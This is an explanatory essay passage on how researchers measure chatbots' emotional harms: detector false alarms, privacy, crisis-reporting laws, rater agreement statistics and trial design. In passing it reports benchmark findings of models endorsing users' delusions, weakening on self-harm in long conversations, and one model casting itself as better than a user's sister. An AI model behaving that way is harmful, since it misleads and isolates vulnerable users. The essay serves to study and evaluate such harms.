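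OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share with signs of suicidal intent had not changed, about 1.35 million people would show such signs each week. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate of the share.

Moore and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship, and a British estimate that 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. The two figures are compatible because someone who uses AI for emotional purposes once a week may also have many conversations with it about other things.

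Anthropic researchers have also studied disempowerment, in which a chatbot may distort a person's beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in 1,000. They judged only the conversations, so they couldn't tell how many of these users went on to believe or do something they later regretted.

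### Why most flagged users may be false alarms

Suppose a company wants to find the 0.15% of users who show suicidal intent in a given week. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches nine in ten of them, and a specificity of 99%, so it correctly passes 99 in 100 of everyone else. This is what happens with a million users:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 users with suicidal intent | 1,350 | 150 |
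| 998,500 other users | 9,985 | 988,515 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are true cases. In general, where *p* is the share of users who are true cases:

share of flags that are correct = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Among 800 million users, the detector would flag about 9 million a week, 8 million of them wrongly. To make half the flags correct without missing more cases, the company would have to raise the detector's specificity to about 99.86%.

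If a second detector with the same accuracy checked the 11,335 flagged users and made its mistakes independently, 92% of the users it also flagged would be true cases, but the two detectors together would miss 285 of the 1,500 true cases. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a convincing suicide scene in a novel could trigger both.

False alarms can inflate a prevalence estimate as well as a violation rate. In this example, the detector flags 1.1% of users, more than seven times the true share. If OpenAI's 0.15% were simply the share of users flagged, its detector would need a specificity of at least 99.85%, and some or all of the flags could still be wrong.

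For the same reason, the precision of Microsoft's system in ordinary use could differ from 0.86. It was tested on replies to prompts designed to provoke the eight behaviours, so those behaviours were more common than in everyday chats. When behaviours are rarer, false alarms tend to make up a larger share of flags, although everyday replies may also be easier to classify.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how the company responds. It may be acceptable to show a crisis number to seven or eight people who don't need it for each one who does, but having a stranger read all their conversations is much harder to justify.

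### Protecting people's privacy

Users, or in some cases their families, volunteered chat logs to the Stanford team. When a company monitors chats, users may know only that the terms of service allow it, and the friends and relatives they write about have not agreed to the monitoring.

Akpinar and colleagues try to limit the intrusion by analysing only the chatbot's replies. They recommend encrypting the results, restricting access to them, deleting them once they are no longer needed and never using them to judge individual users. They also suggest testing detectors on synthetic chats and existing research collections, so that employees don't routinely have to read customers' conversations. Analysing only the replies protects users less than it might seem to, because a reply often repeats what the user wrote. For example, "I'm sorry that you've been thinking about ending your life" reveals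 that the user has had suicidal thoughts.

Avoiding human review also prevents a company from finding out how often a detector is wrong, because accuracy on synthetic conversations may not carry over to real ones. The company could ask users for permission to review a small random sample of their conversations, but users who refuse may differ from those who agree.

Privacy also limits what outsiders can learn from the Stanford logs. For DelusionEval, software replaced names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then looked for anything it had missed. They could check stretches of 20 messages but could not reliably check hundreds, so they did not release the longer versions. Other researchers therefore can't readily repeat the test in which GPT-5.4 became less likely to discourage self-harm. The replacements also sometimes gave people full names with professional titles, which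 could have made the test recognizable to a model and affected the results.

### Laws on crisis protocols and reporting

Companies choose which of these figures to publish, but some American states have begun to require more disclosure. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols, without identifying any users.

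Legislators in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills this year, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). Most of the recent laws aim to reduce emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking.

JCOTS sees little practical difference between companion chatbots and general chatbots used for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design. The Stanford logs support this view, since at least nine of the 19 participants used ChatGPT. A law that covered only apps sold as companions could have missed many of these cases.

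A count of referrals is also hard to interpret. If a company reported 2 million referrals one year and 3 million the next, more of its users might be in crisis, or it might have more users, a better detector or more false alarms. With the detector in the example above, about 88% of referrals would go to people who had shown no suicidal intent. To interpret the count, a regulator would need the number of users and the results of human checks on a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

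JCOTS recommends making companies disclose more, partly because voluntary commitments by social media companies were largely ineffective. It acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population, but argues that the extreme cases justify acting before the science is settled. Better evidence could take a long time to arrive if the companies that hold the data don't have to share it. But a badly designed rule could encourage companies to show a hotline number at every mention of sadness, which would increase referrals without necessarily helping anyone.

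Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised records of harmful events, along with borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The borderline cases matter because a warning sign is useful only if it is more common before a crisis than in conversations that end well. Many of the 19 participants had repeated crises while using a chatbot, so the researchers doubt that giving out phone numbers is enough for everyone. They suggest that companies explore having trained crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation. Someone would first have to separate true cases from false alarms, and users would need to know that a person might read their messages.

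## Why is emotional harm hard to measure?

A company that monitors its chatbot can see when a user writes that he feels hopeless, but not whether he slept that night or saw his friends that month. To learn whether the chatbot harmed him, researchers have to define harm and estimate what his life would have been like without the chatbot. The worst outcomes are also so rare that most studies don't include one.

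### Distress, dependence and illness

Emotional harm can include distress, dependence and illness, and not all of these make a person feel bad. Distress is a feeling that may pass within an hour. Dependence is a pattern of needing something, and a dependent user may feel fine as long as the chatbot is available. Illness is a condition that a clinician diagnoses, and someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever. The dependent user and the manic one could therefore both get excellent scores on a mood questionnaire.

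Some distress is healthy. In exposure therapy, a woman with OCD who fears a door handle has to touch it and go without reassurance, which will frighten her. If a tester measured her anxiety ten minutes later, a chatbot that helped her do this would look worse than one that told her again that she was safe.

These are problems of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. According to the MIT Media Lab, only 16% of the benchmarks in that review included any statistical testing.

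Trials of chatbots mostly rely on questionnaires. The UCLA Loneliness Scale covers feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship, and Fang and colleagues used a similar eight-question scale. Their measure of emotional dependence covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. A widower who talks to Replika every evening might score high on both loneliness and dependence, yet call those evenings the best part of his day. Many people would give similar answers about a close friend. To tell whether he has been harmed, a researcher would also need to ask whether he still sees his daughter and whether he has tried to cut down and failed.

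Two studies of loneliness show how much the choice of measure matters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness just before and after talking to a chatbot each day for a week. On average, their ratings fell by about a fifth during a session. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which students at the university completed the UCLA loneliness scale before and after two weeks of daily chats. They reported less negative mood after chatting than other students did after writing in a journal, but their loneliness did not fall.

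Both results could be right, because a chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely in general. Researchers can best address this by measuring mood, loneliness, dependence and daily functioning separately, and by stating before the study starts which changes would count as harm.

Benchmarks need the same scrutiny. One component of ImpactBench checks whether a model intrudes on the user's planning, and all ten models failed every test for undesirable behaviour in that component. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to audit the rubric and the judge's decisions before attributing the failures to the models. Outside experts who reviewed examples from several parts of ImpactBench considered them adequate tests in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and rejected them in three.

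### The same words and different users

In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user complained that their sister had given them unwanted advice about their stress at work. Gemini 3.7 Flash's output included a concession that it lacked human empathy, but described it as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". One real user might laugh at this and ring her sister, while another who already suspects that her sister despises her might stop answering the sister's calls. A rater who sees only the reply can't tell which user received it, and the second user's isolation might take months to develop.

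Morrin and colleagues, several of them psychiatrists, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that even a full transcript doesn't reliably show a person's mental state. Two people can write similar messages even though one is calm and the other highly agitated. They add that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least, while someone whose speech is hard to follow may be no danger to anyone.

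One recommendation is to score every turn of a conversation and check short tests against much longer ones. For example, in an OpenAI test of up to 40 turns on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

Scoring more turns shows more about how the chatbot behaves, but it still doesn't show what happened to the user. Akpinar and colleagues therefore call the behaviours they detect risk factors, as doctors do with high blood pressure. One high reading doesn't mean that a patient will have a stroke, but decades of follow-up have shown that people with high readings have more strokes. No such follow-up exists yet for the chatbot behaviours.

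### Compared with a friend, a journal or nobody

The UBC study randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three activities. One group chatted with Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, another texted a fellow student they didn't know, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another student reported feeling less lonely.

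Whether the chatbot Sam looks harmful depends on what it is compared with. Sam may have left a student lonelier than texting a classmate would have. Compared with writing in a journal, it left her no lonelier and in a better mood, but with only about 100 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in loneliness. UBC stresses that the results don't show that chatbots make people lonelier.

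Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return it when their partner was a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that caring for someone else may be what eases loneliness. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary how much care students could give, so it can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as the hope of making a friend on campus.

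The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly adult. For people who want professional help, the alternative to a chatbot may be a waiting list. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites median waits of 43 to 67 days for psychiatric services in the United States. Researchers could ask participants at the start what they would do without the chatbot, include the most common alternatives as comparison groups, and report separately on people who have nobody to turn to.

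Measuring a chatbot's effect is harder with a single patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause. To measure its contribution, they would need to know how the same patient would have fared after taking the same substances without using the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, cautions that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. The term describes symptoms that began or worsened while someone was using a chatbot, and that timing doesn't show that the chatbot caused them.

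### What agreement statistics mean

Researchers often ask experts to judge a chatbot's replies and then check how well the experts agree. The percentage of replies they agree on can be misleading. Suppose two psychologists each flag 30 of 1,000 replies as harmful, but only ten of the same ones. They agree on 96% of the replies, mostly because neither flagged 950 of them. If each had flagged 30 at random, they would still have agreed on about 94.2%.

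Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the psychologists, this is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used for VERA-MH, can also handle missing ratings. All three fall below 0 when raters disagree more than they would by chance. By one common convention, an alpha of 0.80 is good, and researchers shouldn't draw conclusions from ratings with an alpha below 0.67.

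ImpactBench's external panel had 19 experts in fields such as psychology and human-AI interaction. For each of four metrics, four or five of them rated the same nine conversations. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, and was lowest on whether a model had helped someone learn in steps. All four values fell below the 0.67 threshold, though they are rough estimates with so few conversations. The LLM judge matched the experts' majority verdict 83.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.667. But when five experts split three to two, a judge that matches the majority still disagrees with two of them.

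DelusionEval uses the scoring rules from the study of 19 people's chat logs. In that study, Moore and colleagues found a kappa of 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the LLM judge and the human majority. The judge matched the majority 77.9% of the time. People can disagree even on a single, fairly narrow question. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), three raters decided whether messages endorsed a delusion, using a definition that excluded jokes and fiction. Their kappa was 0.60 for the chatbots' messages and 0.53 for the users'.

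A judge tuned to such labels can predict, imperfectly, what most of these raters would say. This doesn't show that it can detect harm, because the raters didn't know what had happened to the users. The figure of 0.566 may also not apply exactly to DelusionEval, because Moore and colleagues used a different model as the judge for it.

A judge like this can still compare models if the difference is large. When its mistakes are equally common for two models, they shrink the measured difference:

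measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, a true difference of 20 percentage points would be measured as 14. Such errors can't explain why GPT-5.4 endorsed far fewer delusions than GPT-4o in DelusionEval. But the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, less than half a percentage point, is too small to mean much. The judge can also create a false difference if it misreads one model's style more often than another's.

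### Psychiatrists with different standards

More training for raters doesn't always solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

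The study's main measure was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The correlation could be low partly because the replies were alike, but that can't explain why the psychiatrists' average scores differed so much.

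The psychiatrists differed most over whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave a high score only if the reply said that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and did suggest professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which doesn't reflect either psychiatrist's standard.

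Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that neither averaging nor more raters would resolve it. They are right about averaging, but clearer questions could help. A form could ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both answers, and the developer would then have to decide openly which of the two a reply must do.

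VERA-MH's results support this. Its clinicians chose from specific descriptions of what the chatbot had done, and they agreed much better.

| Study | Agreement among people | Agreement between the judge and the majority |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Chat logs of delusional spirals | 0.613 | 0.566 |
| ImpactBench, four metrics | 0.121 to 0.538 | 0.667 |
| Jafari and colleagues, eight factors | −0.203 to 0.209 | Not applicable |

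The second row and ImpactBench's judge figure are kappas, and the rest are alphas. VERA-MH's clinicians all worked for the same company, which may have given them a shared standard. When raters disagree, testers should publish the individual ratings so readers can see whether a score of 3 means everyone found the reply mediocre or half found it dangerous.

### Rare failures and rare injuries

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent conversations and the chatbot never fails. To find the highest failure rate that fits this result, she can ask what rate, *p*, would give a run of 300 successes only 5% of the time:

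(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

Repeating a prompt doesn't test a model in new situations. Stamatis and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 six questions about suicide that clinicians had rated as very high risk, 100 times each. It gave direct answers in 13.67% of the runs, nearly all of them to one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time. The 600 runs gave a good estimate for those six questions, but little evidence of how the model would respond to others.

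Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. They found no missed suicide risk, but in three conversations (0.015%) the user mentioned self-injury and received no crisis resources. With only three cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.044%. Clinicians read only conversations that an LLM judge had flagged and Ash's own detector had missed, so they would not have found a veiled hint that both systems overlooked.

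The paper emphasises that Ash failed much more often on published test sets than in real use. But the tests covered only Ash's language model, while in real use a separate detector also displayed crisis resources. The difference could come from the detector as well as from the difficulty of the test prompts.

All of these figures describe failures by a chatbot. Injuries to users are probably rarer, and detecting them takes a much larger study. Suppose 0.1% of people would have a serious mental health crisis during a trial, and a chatbot doubles that to 0.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is:

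n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

The trial would need about 47,000 people in total, compared with 981 in the four-week trial of ChatGPT, and would probably record only about 24 crises in one group and 47 in the other. If half of the chatbot group ignored their instructions and didn't use the chatbot, that group's crisis rate would fall to 0.15%, and each group would need about 78,000 people.

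### What research ethics allows

The most direct test would recruit people prone to psychosis and give half of them a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. No ethics committee should approve it, because it would expose people to something the researchers already suspect is dangerous. Leaving vulnerable people out would make the trial easier to approve, but researchers would then learn little about the people who most need protection.

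A more acceptable trial would start with people who already use an agreeable chatbot and switch a random half of them to a version that questions false beliefs. If that half did better than the other, this would be evidence that the chatbot's agreeableness had been harming them, and the researchers would not have exposed anyone new to it. The other half would still be using a chatbot the researchers distrust, so clinicians would need to monitor both groups and stop the trial early if one did clearly worse.

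Studies of text face fewer obstacles than studies of people, which is one reason there is much more evidence about what chatbots write than about what happens to users. For example, Jafari and colleagues' study was exempt from ethics review because its psychiatrists rated AI replies and no patients took part.

A university researcher who wants to compare two versions of a chatbot normally needs consent and ethical approval, while a company can switch millions of people from one version to another overnight. The switch may affect people in the same way as a study would, but nobody learns much from it without a comparison group.

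### Following people after the chat

Morrin and colleagues propose measuring people soon after they use a chatbot. Participants would report how certain they were of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they felt and how much they wanted to keep chatting. Researchers would also track their sleep and later behaviour. These changes happen quickly and are probably much more common than hospital admissions. If a chatbot raised the share of people with badly disrupted sleep from 10% to 12%, a trial would need only about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

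Greater certainty isn't always harmful. Someone who becomes surer that a vaccine is safe has probably benefited, so researchers would have to choose carefully which beliefs to measure. Sleep seems more promising because a watch can record it and researchers don't have to judge whose beliefs are right. But poor sleep can be an early symptom of mania as well as a trigger, so recording would need to start before heavy chatbot use does.

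Short-term measures are useful only if they predict later harm. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives, until a large trial showed that some of the drugs increased deaths. The loneliness studies suggest a similar risk, since relief right after a session may not last two weeks. Researchers would therefore need to follow some participants for a year or more to see whether those who became more certain or slept less were more likely to fall ill later.

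The second proposal is for clinicians to report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, which a transcript could show. Morrin and colleagues hope the proposal will replace anecdotes with rates, but reports of suspected cases can't do that alone, because they include no comparison group and their number would rise as more doctors heard of the problem. Researchers would avoid both weaknesses by asking every patient admitted with psychosis, and comparable people who are not ill, about their chatbot use.

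Third, Morrin and colleagues propose linking transcripts to health records, which list admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. This is the best of the three proposals for serious harm that appears late, because it wouldn't rely on participants returning a questionnaire. It would need many volunteers, because if 0.1% of users had a crisis each year, 10,000 volunteers would provide about ten cases a year. Health records also omit people who never seek care, and someone who is acutely ill may not be able to give valid consent. To protect privacy, Morrin and colleagues recommend storing names separately and keeping the data in secure research environments.

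A company could create the comparison group through a staged rollout, releasing a new model to accounts in random order, with some waiting several months. A large company would have enough accounts to fill many groups of 23,500. The comparison would last only until the second group received the model, so a delay of four weeks couldn't reveal dependence that takes a year to develop. A long delay would be hard to justify if there was already good evidence that the new model was safer.

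A company that updates its chatbot can't rely on chat logs alone to measure the effect on users. Suppose the new model responds coldly to people in distress, and they stop confiding in it. The number of messages about suicide would fall, and the update would look like a success. Surveys of a random sample of users, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, could detect a rise in common problems such as loneliness. To detect a rise in rare crises, the company would need to link its data to the health records of users who had consented.

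Independent researchers should be able to check such results, because a company has an interest in which outcomes it measures and which it publishes. They could publish their questions in advance, run their analyses inside a secure system and take away only totals. This would also let them study conversations too long to anonymise reliably, such as the longer versions of DelusionEval's histories. They would need the date each account changed model and a record of how the company chose the order. Without these, they couldn't tell whether the people who switched first already differed from the others.
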